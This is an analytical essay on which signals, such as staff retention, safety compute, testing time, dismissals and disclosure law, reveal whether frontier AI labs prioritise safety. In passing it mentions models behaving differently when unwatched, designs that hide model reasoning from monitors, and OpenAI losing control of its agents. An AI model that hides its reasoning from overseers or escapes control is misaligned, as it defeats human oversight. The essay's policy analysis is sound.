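| A chance to sell shares | An employee who can afford to stop working | Staff of all kinds leave soon after a sale |
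| A start-up or better offer | Lilian Weng, from OpenAI to Thinking Machines | Capability researchers leave at a similar rate |
| Another lab's safety team | John Schulman, from OpenAI to Anthropic | Safety staff move mostly in one direction between two labs |
| A new job in the same lab | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, to healthcare | Transfers rise while resignations don't |
| Fear of the whole industry | Jacob Coxon | Careful and careless labs both lose people |

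One person can fit several rows. Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and then for Thinking Machines in February 2025. An analyst who saw only the first move might conclude that he preferred Anthropic's approach to safety. The second suggests that he was also drawn to a start-up run by former colleagues.

Moves between labs' safety teams should be considered separately from other departures because they don't reduce the total number of people working on safety. Suppose 12 safety researchers move from one lab to another in a year and two move the other way. If the labs have safety teams of similar size and pay about the same, the 12 probably think their work will matter more at the second lab. They may be wrong, but they know more than outsiders do. If the second lab pays twice as much, they may have moved for the money, so outsiders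 can infer little from the moves.

Low turnover isn't necessarily a good sign. A complacent lab may have a content safety team because its most demanding members left years ago, or because it hires people who seldom object. High pay can also keep unhappy people in their jobs. An audit showing that safety staff had left at twice the rate of their colleagues for three years, with no such gap at rival labs, would be much stronger evidence than any resignation letter. Such a finding seems perhaps four times as likely at a complacent lab as at a reinvesting one, which would lower an observer's confidence in reinvestment from 50 to 20 per cent.

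### Robinson's argument about culture

David Robinson's resignation is more informative than most because he saw what OpenAI knew about each new model before release. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier releases and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, so he was criticising a system he had helped to build.

Robinson mainly criticises iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding its problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He wrote in The Atlantic that "the time for trial and error is over." According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he argues that the practice makes periodic failures inevitable and that these failures grow as models become more capable.

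Learning from mistakes may not be enough if the hazard grows faster than the lab learns. Suppose a lab has eight failures in one year and learns enough from them to halve the number each year, to four and then two. If the average failure costs $1 million in the first year and that average grows fivefold each year, the total cost rises from $8 million to $20 million to $50 million.

Robinson blames the practice on a culture of extreme confidence. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying OpenAI's approach to safety "starts with unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He wants labs to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one human error can't cause a disaster. He also wants them to hire safety experts from such industries and to wait for new science before building much more capable systems.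 He argues that better engineering won't be enough, because nobody yet knows how to ensure that a model behaves well when no one is watching.

In the responses collected by Zvi Mowshowitz, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core criticism "substantial and correct" and added that practices which had worked a year earlier were no longer sufficient. Miles Brundage, who once helped to spread the idea of iterative deployment, still thinks labs should learn from experience, but he objects to releasing models with flaws the labs already know about, because this speeds up sales without teaching them much. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" defended iterative deployment, arguing that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the industry will have learned that from deploying this way.

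That defence may be correct about the past, but it doesn't help Hugging Face, which suffered some of the harm that taught the lesson and hadn't agreed to it. Brundage's distinction also suggests counting the serious known faults that a lab has not fixed when it releases a model. The count would be a useful test of Robinson's claim if someone outside the lab checked the list of faults.

Robinson puts culture ahead of law, but he also thinks that stronger incentives for safety must come from outside the companies. These views are consistent only if outside pressure can change a company's culture as well as add rules. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* may test whether it can. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's culture prioritised growth over safety and that the company failed to follow its own policies. If both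 allegations are true, OpenAI had rules but lacked the culture to keep them, as we would expect if Robinson is right.

OpenAI replied to Robinson that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary, and that it was improving its monitoring and its work with outside evaluators. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said he alone decided to speak. The firm may be why so many people heard his criticism, but it doesn't explain why he made it. His resignation and his reasons seem about twice as likely at a complacent lab as at one that reinvests its lead in safety, so an observer who was 50 per cent confident that OpenAI was reinvesting would become 33 per cent confident.

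### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. Dismissals should be counted separately from resignations because they reflect the employer's judgment of the employee.

Balesni and Korbak had spent months arguing that labs should keep models' written reasoning readable, so that people could monitor it. Some staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models think for longer while writing down less. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that Balesni discussed a proposal against such designs with a board member and a senior executive. He says that, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it, he also shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then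 chief scientist at Redwood Research. Greenblatt worked as a contractor on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. While looking for the source of the leak, OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, the company dismissed them. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being the site's source.

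The accounts of the reason differ.

| Who | Account of the dismissal |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The three repeatedly broke clear policies on sensitive information; raising safety concerns had nothing to do with it |
| Korbak | OpenAI told him that the reason was how he communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking |
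| Wang | OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email |

Wang says she once needed access to the inbox for her work and had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove that access. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told the Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem, but didn't say what was. It also said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that, according to OpenAI, the mishandling of information went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group.

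OpenAI's account is plausible. Almost any company would investigate a leak about the design of its best model, and disappearing messages would look suspicious even if, as Korbak says, they are a normal security precaution in Silicon Valley. OpenAI also has a legitimate reason not to discuss employees' conduct in public, but that doesn't explain why, by the researchers' account, it never told them in writing what they had mishandled. In its public statement, quoted in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI promised to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Staff can't tell whether that promise covers them unless they know what the three researchers did wrong.

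An independent reviewer could check whether the policy existed in writing before the messages were sent and whether OpenAI applied it equally to other teams. The researchers' suspicion of a pretext would be much more credible if ten product engineers had used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs. If OpenAI had dismissed those engineers too, dismissing the researchers would look like ordinary, though severe, protection of secrets.

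Without such a review, the dismissals seem about 1.5 times as likely at a complacent lab as at a reinvesting one. That would lower an observer's confidence in reinvestment from 50 to 40 per cent. This evidence isn't independent of Robinson's resignation, because all four people worked at the same company during the same turbulent summer.

The effect on other staff could matter more than the reason for the dismissals. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Suppose five employees know that a team has switched off its monitor, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of telling an outside evaluator. The evaluator then has an 83 per cent chance of hearing about it. If fear lowers each employee's chance of telling to 10 per cent, the evaluator's chance of hearing falls to 41 per cent, even though the evaluator has the same formal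 access.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. That has not happened. OpenAI included METR among the assessors it announced in November. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Balesni said part of him hoped for an innocent explanation, that tired and suspicious people had run the investigation badly. An investigation like that would be a sign of bad management rather than complacency.

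Earlier disputes were similar. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from the advocacy group Demand Progress, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed a safety executive after she opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI dismissed her because of her opposition.

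Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, an engineer, is suing xAI. He says the company dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders. The court may establish the facts, since a lawsuit can force a company to produce internal messages, which would be better evidence than either side's public statements.

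### Secrecy agreements, shares and the law

Most people who leave a lab say nothing in public. Their silence may mean they had no complaint, or that they had too much to lose by complaining. Kokotajlo said he gave up his OpenAI shares to remain free to criticise the company. At the time, OpenAI's exit papers asked departing staff to promise not to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing vested shares. OpenAI dropped these terms in May 2024 after they became public.

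The value of silence as evidence depends heavily on such terms. Suppose ten safety researchers leave a lab in one year, and that all ten have serious complaints if the lab is complacent but none do if it is careful. Suppose also that each researcher with a complaint would speak out with probability 0.2 if free to do so, or 0.05 if they would lose their shares.

| Terms for leavers | Chance that all ten stay silent at the complacent lab | Likelihood ratio of silence | Confidence in the careful lab, starting from 50% |
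|---|---|---|---|
| Free to speak | 11% | 9.3 | 90% |
| Would lose their shares | 60% | 1.7 | 63% |

The example exaggerates the contrast between the two labs, but it shows why an assessor should read the exit agreement before drawing conclusions from former staff's silence. That silence is more credible if the lab publishes its standard agreement and releases former staff from any promise not to criticise it. A careful lab would have very little to lose by doing both.

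Unvested shares encourage unhappy staff to wait before leaving, so departures may bunch together after a vesting date even if the staff became unhappy months earlier. Coxon's decision not to wait was therefore unusual. Many concerned employees speak up without leaving. According to KJZZ, more than a thousand staff at top AI companies signed an open letter in July that called for slower development, and a count of resignations would miss almost all of them.

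California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and may not use a contract to prevent such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee proves in court that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

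The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers, and colleagues with the power to investigate the problem, but not reports to journalists or outside evaluators. Balesni's conversations inside OpenAI might qualify if he reasonably believed that the new designs posed a catastrophic danger, but his messages to Greenblatt would not. An essay like Robinson's by a current employee of the lab would not qualify either.

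Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how their staff may talk to auditors. A lab could go further and promise in every employment contract not to punish anyone for answering an approved evaluator's questions. That promise would be riskier for a complacent lab than for a careful one, because a complacent lab's staff would have more problems to disclose.

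## Which signals outsiders can observe

Outsiders, meaning people without access to a lab's internal systems and records, depend on what the lab chooses to publish, what it must publish by law and what they can work out for themselves. Regulators are outsiders too, except that labs must report some information to them.

### Four observers and seven signals

The table shows how well four kinds of observer could see each signal in November 2026. "Direct" means the observer can see the fact itself or the records behind it. "Estimated" means they must infer it from other facts. "Reported" means the lab states it and nobody outside the lab checks it. The embedded evaluators in the table have the access that Anthropic gives METR. OpenAI's assessors would have fewer "direct" entries, because each may examine only agreed topics.

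| Signal | The public | Regulators | Embedded evaluators | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety headcount | Estimated | Estimated | Direct | Direct |
| Safety's share of compute | Reported by Anthropic, hidden at other labs | Same as the public | Direct, if they can read the job logs | Estimated |
| Testing time | Direct where testers publish dates, otherwise hidden | Direct for tests they run themselves | Direct | Direct |
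| Access for external evaluators | Direct where evaluators publish their terms, otherwise reported | Same as the public | Direct | Reported |
| Release delays | Direct for release dates, reported for pauses | Same as the public | Direct | Direct |
| Incident response | Reported | Reported, sometimes in more detail | Direct | Direct for those involved, hidden from the rest |
| Retention of safety staff | Estimated | Estimated | Estimated | Estimated |

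Retention is the only signal that none of the four sees directly. Employees notice when a colleague leaves, but only the personnel department knows each team's exit rate and the terms on which people left. Evaluators with the same access as employees don't normally see personnel files either.

Regulators see little more than the public does, although they could demand much more. The Indian Express reports that in October the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, formally demanded information from Anthropic about subjects including the safety and security of its products. Such a demand can reveal undisclosed records, but the agency has to know what to ask for. It would probably not request the rate at which alignment researchers leave unless someone had suggested that it mattered.

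Independent researchers can fill some of the gaps. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with estimates of researcher headcount and the distribution of compute, for which public sources already exist. Those estimates would improve the totals used to calculate the share of staff or compute devoted to safety, but not the count of people or chips working on it.

Even direct evidence about a lab goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and they want each conclusion to lapse once its assumptions no longer hold. Observers should therefore note the date of each piece of evidence, especially if the lab has released a new model since.

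### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

Anthropic publicly filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). As a listed company, it has to keep publishing accounts, so outsiders can follow some of its totals over time.

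Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down that spending by use, partly using its own estimates.

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
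| Free access to Claude (at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Neither this breakdown nor The Indian Express's account of the filing has a separate line for safety. Most safety research presumably falls under research and development, along with training new models. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers.

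An outsider can still estimate Anthropic's spending on safety compute by combining the prospectus with the company's statement that 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety in one week of July. Six per cent of the half-year's $5.93 billion in compute spending is about $360 million, or 2 per cent of revenue. The estimate is rough, because the week fell just after the half-year ended and the $5.93 billion includes the staff's own use of Claude. If only $4 billion of it paid for research, the safety figure would be $240 million. But an outsider who knew neither number could not have told whether Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars or billions.

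The headcount is easier to misuse, because dividing an old count of safety staff by a newer total makes almost any fast-growing lab look as if it is neglecting safety. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic in March. If the company grew at a steady rate from the end of 2024, it had about 3,350 employees that month, which would make the safety share 3.6 per cent. Dividing the same 119 by the 5,300 employees it had six months later gives 2.2 per cent.

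Investors can sue if figures in the prospectus are false, but no government agency has vouched for those figures. Anthropic has to state on the cover that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share offerings, has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". On 1 June, almost five months before the public filing, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft to the SEC. Seeing the draft early gave the agency no particular advantage in judging safety, since its job is to check that investors get the information they need.

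The same focus on investors explains why the prospectus devotes much more space to dangers than to safety work. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* counts 88 risk factors over 93 pages. In one of them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warns that new models could arrive so quickly that it may not have enough time to evaluate and safeguard them. The warning gives no figure for testing time. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks. A complacent lab would therefore give such a warning as readily as a careful one. The month-long delay to a training run is better evidence because it is a past event that someone could check.

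Anthropic estimates in its prospectus that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. This figure may be useful because the company didn't offer it as a sign of its own virtue. The Tech Portal puts revenue for that period at $33.24 billion, so these customers paid about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The Indian Express explains that Anthropic keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates them. Stricter enforcement would therefore reduce its revenue, which makes enforcement a possible test of its priorities.

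The number is hard to interpret on its own. Anthropic expects it to fall as enforcement improves, but it would also fall if the company put less effort into finding violations. Mint thinks it probably counts rival labs that train their models on Claude's answers, and stopping them is in Anthropic's commercial interest. A separate figure for customers who sought help with weapons or cyberattacks would be far more informative.

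### Promises to investors and to the public

A stock market listing also lets outsiders compare what a company tells different audiences. On the day trading began, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him as saying that the company would not give in to business or political pressure. Yet thezvi concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic will not pace frontier development on its own, and that the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

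The two are consistent if Amodei meant only that Anthropic would finish its own safety checks, however long they took. But even that goes further than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which does not commit it to delay when a close competitor has weak safety measures. An observer should give the listing-day promise little weight until Anthropic writes it into the policy or keeps it when doing so visibly sets the company back.

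Public shareholders can't force Anthropic either to reinvest its lead in safety or to grow complacent. The seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters through a single special share, and a trust set up to protect the company's mission elects four of the seven directors. This arrangement would help managers who wanted to delay a profitable model against investors' wishes, but it would equally protect managers who had grown complacent. It is therefore weak evidence at most for either outcome, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

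The listing will also make retention harder to interpret. Most existing shareholders can't sell all their shares for up to 180 days, although employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of theirs from the first day. Many staff will therefore be free to sell by about the middle of May 2027. If 20 safety researchers leave that summer, an assessor should first check whether product engineers left at the same rate.

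### What the laws make visible

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, but these summaries aren't public. New York's RAISE Act will impose broadly similar duties from January 2027.

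The European code of practice requires more detail, but most of it goes to the EU's AI Office. Companies that sign the code send the office a full report on each model and publish a summary only if this is needed to assess or reduce the risk. The code is also the only one of these rules that deals directly with resources. Signatories promise to give the people who manage severe risks appropriate staff, money and computing power.

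| Signal | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety headcount | No requirement | Appropriate staff, but no published number |
| Safety's share of compute | No requirement | Appropriate compute, but no published number |
| Testing time | A summary of results, but not the number of days | Enough time, with 20 business days as an example |
| Access for external evaluators | A statement of how far they took part | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
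| Release delays | No requirement to report them | A promise to hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable |
| Incident response | Reports to the state by fixed deadlines | Reports to the AI Office by fixed deadlines |
| Retention of safety staff | Protection for whistleblowers, but no exit rate | A promise not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns, but no exit rate |

Incident response is the best covered of the seven, but even there the first reports go to governments. None of these rules makes a lab tell the public how many safety staff it has, what share of its compute they use, how many days its testers had or how many of them left. A lab could let all four figures worsen for years without breaking a disclosure rule, as long as its framework and model reports were accurate.

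SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit of those documents either. It relies on penalties of up to $1 million per violation for false statements. Anthropic earned about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so the maximum penalty for one violation would equal roughly 16 minutes of revenue. Damage to its reputation would probably cost far more, but only if someone discovered the false statement, and outsiders can't check most of the relevant facts.

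### Voluntary promises to the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord on advanced AI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

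All six companies signed, so signing doesn't distinguish a careful lab from a complacent one. The auditor might be able to tell them apart, since with broad access it could see most of the seven signals. But the public would learn about those signals only if the auditor could publish figures as well as a general verdict. The audit's usefulness therefore depends on terms such as who chooses the auditor and who may read the report.

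Earlier promises show how hard this kind of agreement is to check from outside. In 2023, AI companies made eight commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and research on social risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the wording of these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024. A company passed an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had kept the promise. Two researchers scored every case independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

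| Company or group | Share of indicators passed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Average of all 16 | 53.3% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

OpenAI ranked first overall but failed the indicator most closely related to safety effort, which measured whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. To pass, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI company, passed. This indicator is more useful than the total score for detecting complacency.

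Some points were also easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, although eight of the 16 made no models that produce either. All 16 passed an indicator for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government consortium. Wang and colleagues did not count membership as proof that any company had shared information about risks there.

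Low scores are just as ambiguous. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, but a company may have excellent security and say little about it so as not to help thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that the companies had promised to take security measures, not to publish proof of them. The paper's abstract gives the average score for weight security as 17 per cent and its results section gives 22.9 per cent, but only the lower figure can be right. The 16 companies were scored on three one-point indicators, for a maximum of 48 points in all. Eleven companies scored nothing and the three best got two points each. Even if the remaining two had equalled the best, the total would have been 10 points, or 21 per cent.

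The study also can't show reinvestment, because a company could pass an indicator by doing what it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done and what they changed because of a promise, perhaps six months after making it. They also want commitments to be precise, suited to each kind of company and publicly verifiable. Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, and labs that mainly train models all signed the 2026 accord, so it may repeat the old problem of asking very different companies for the same thing.

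### What composite grades measure

Composite grades are meant to save readers from judging the evidence themselves. For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts reads public documents and companies' survey answers, then gives each company a letter grade in several areas. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. No company scored above a D on plans for controlling AI that could surpass people.

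Stanford's public Foundation Model Transparency Index is meant to measure only how much AI developers disclose. Wang and colleagues describe it as an annual score on 100 indicators, covering the resources used to build a model, the model's properties and its use in society. In the December 2025 edition, IBM came first with 95 points, while the average was about 41. IBM is not a frontier lab, and its models pose much smaller risks than those of OpenAI or Anthropic. Its score is good evidence that it publishes a lot.

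The AI Safety Index comes closer to measuring safety effort, because its experts judge the quality of what companies do. But they can judge only what they can see, and they also grade companies on information sharing. When four of nine companies ignored the survey for a later edition, the experts had less evidence of any good work those companies had done in private.

In an index that relies on public documents, disclosure can outweigh effort. Suppose that one lab, Rowan, meets 25 of 30 safety standards but publishes evidence for only 15 of them, while another, Willow, meets 18 and documents them all. Rowan would score 15 points and Willow 18. Every mark would be correct by the index's rules, but the lab that meets fewer standards would rank higher.

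Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, suggest a structure that would make this mistake easier to notice. They propose to grade labs' safety frameworks from A to F on seven criteria in three groups:

- effectiveness, or whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the lab followed it;
- adherence, or whether the lab is likely to follow it;
- assurance, or whether outsiders can understand and check it.

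Separate marks for assurance and adherence would distinguish a lab that scores high on assurance and low on adherence from a secretive lab that keeps its promises, a difference that an average would hide. One adherence criterion is whether the people who carry out the framework have the power to do so, which is close to what most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's critics want to know.

Alaga and colleagues accept that many of the rubric's criteria are hard to measure objectively and that it gives them all equal weight, although they probably don't matter equally. They propose grading through surveys of outside researchers, surveys combined with workshops, or audits. Only an auditor with confidential information could grade adherence to the framework with much confidence, because an outside panel would have to guess from the framework's wording and the lab's past conduct.

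They also hope that public grades will start a race to the top, because companies want to look responsible. Grades may improve the quality of labs' documents, but they are less likely to improve the work behind them, since a lab can improve a document in a week and raise its composite grade that way.

### Whether disclosure penalises the open lab

Publishing an unflattering number exposes a lab to criticism that a lab with a worse number can avoid by staying silent. OpenAI told California how many times it had lost control of its agents, and the state's attorney general then used the figure when he announced a lawsuit. Critics can compare Anthropic's 6 per cent with proposals for a third, but they can't do the same for rivals that publish nothing. If this usually happens, managers will learn to disclose less, and outsiders will have the least information about the labs that most need watching.

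In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that companies may disclose information without a law requiring it if readers are suspicious enough of silence. Suppose that four labs spend 12, 8, 6 and 2 per cent of their research compute on safety, and that readers assume a silent lab spends the average of all the silent ones. If nobody publishes, readers assume each lab spends 7 per cent, so the lab at 12 per cent gains by publishing. The average for the other three then falls to 5.3 per cent, so the labs at 8 and 6 per cent gain by publishing too. Only the lab at 2 per cent stays silent, and readers can infer that it spends less than the others.

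The result depends on publishing doing a lab almost no harm. Suppose publishing hurts a lab as much as losing three percentage points, because critics, rivals and lawyers use the number. The lab at 12 per cent still publishes, since 9 is better than 7. But the lab at 8 per cent would end up with the equivalent of 5, less than the 5.3 that readers assume if it says nothing, so it stays silent, as do the other two. Readers then can't tell a lab that spends 8 per cent from one that spends 2.

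A law requiring all four labs to publish the same figure would remove this reason for silence. No lab would be at a disadvantage for being honest, because its rivals would have to disclose too, and readers would see how the labs actually rank. This is the best argument for common mandatory measures, and it applies well to safety headcount, compute, testing time and exit rates, which labs already know or could easily collect.

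Mandatory reporting works less well for incidents, because the lab with the best monitoring would still report the most. Outsiders could adjust for this only if every lab also had to publish its monitoring coverage and catch rate.

The rule would also need common definitions and an auditor, to stop the lab at 2 per cent from relabelling its capability research as safety research. Labs the law doesn't cover, such as a lab in China or a new American company below the law's threshold, could still stay silent and might gain from doing so. Even when every covered lab has to publish its figures, those figures could still hurt a lab in court or in the press. Lawmakers could reduce that harm by having labs send the most sensitive figures only to regulators, but the public would then have to trust the regulators to act on them.

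Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't justify trust in frontier labs, because many of the important details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. Public documents rarely show the exact conditions of a test or whether the lab softened a bad result. Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and a redacted version to everyone else. This is sensible for the details of a security system, but the case for hiding a simple ratio, such as safety's share of research compute, is weaker because a thief couldn't use it.

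### The most informative signals are the hardest to see

The public can't see most of the signals that would best separate a reinvesting lab from a complacent one. The first column below ranks the signals by the clearest case of each, assuming an auditor has confirmed the facts. For example, moving a tenth of a lab's compute from capability research to safety has a likelihood ratio of 5 or more, while a rise in the share of safety staff has one only slightly above 1. These ratios are guesses, so neighbouring ranks could easily swap.

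| Signal | Rank by informativeness | Rank by visibility to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of compute | 1 | 6 |
| Retention of safety staff | 2 | 7 |
| Access for external evaluators | 3 | 2 |
| Testing time | 4 | 4 |
| Incident response | 5 | 3 |
| Release delays | 6 | 1 |
| Safety headcount | 7 | 5 |

Release delays are easy to see because customers are waiting for the product, but a delay has many possible causes. The share of compute spent on safety has fewer innocent explanations once an auditor has checked it, but outsiders can see it at only one lab and for a single week. Staff retention is even harder to observe because the public hears about only a few departures.

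External access ranks high on both lists, partly because evaluators have their own reasons to publish the terms of their access. It can also make the other signals visible. For example, METR's team at Anthropic could use the job logs to confirm the share of compute used for safety without revealing what any job was for.

Exit rates may be the easiest of the hidden figures to disclose, because every lab knows who has left and rivals would learn little from the number. A lab could publish a three-year average for safety staff beside the same average for its other researchers, counting transfers out of safety work as exits. Averaging would protect individuals and reduce the effect of chance. A regulator could require this before there is agreement on how to classify GPU-hours, though it would still have to decide who counts as safety staff.
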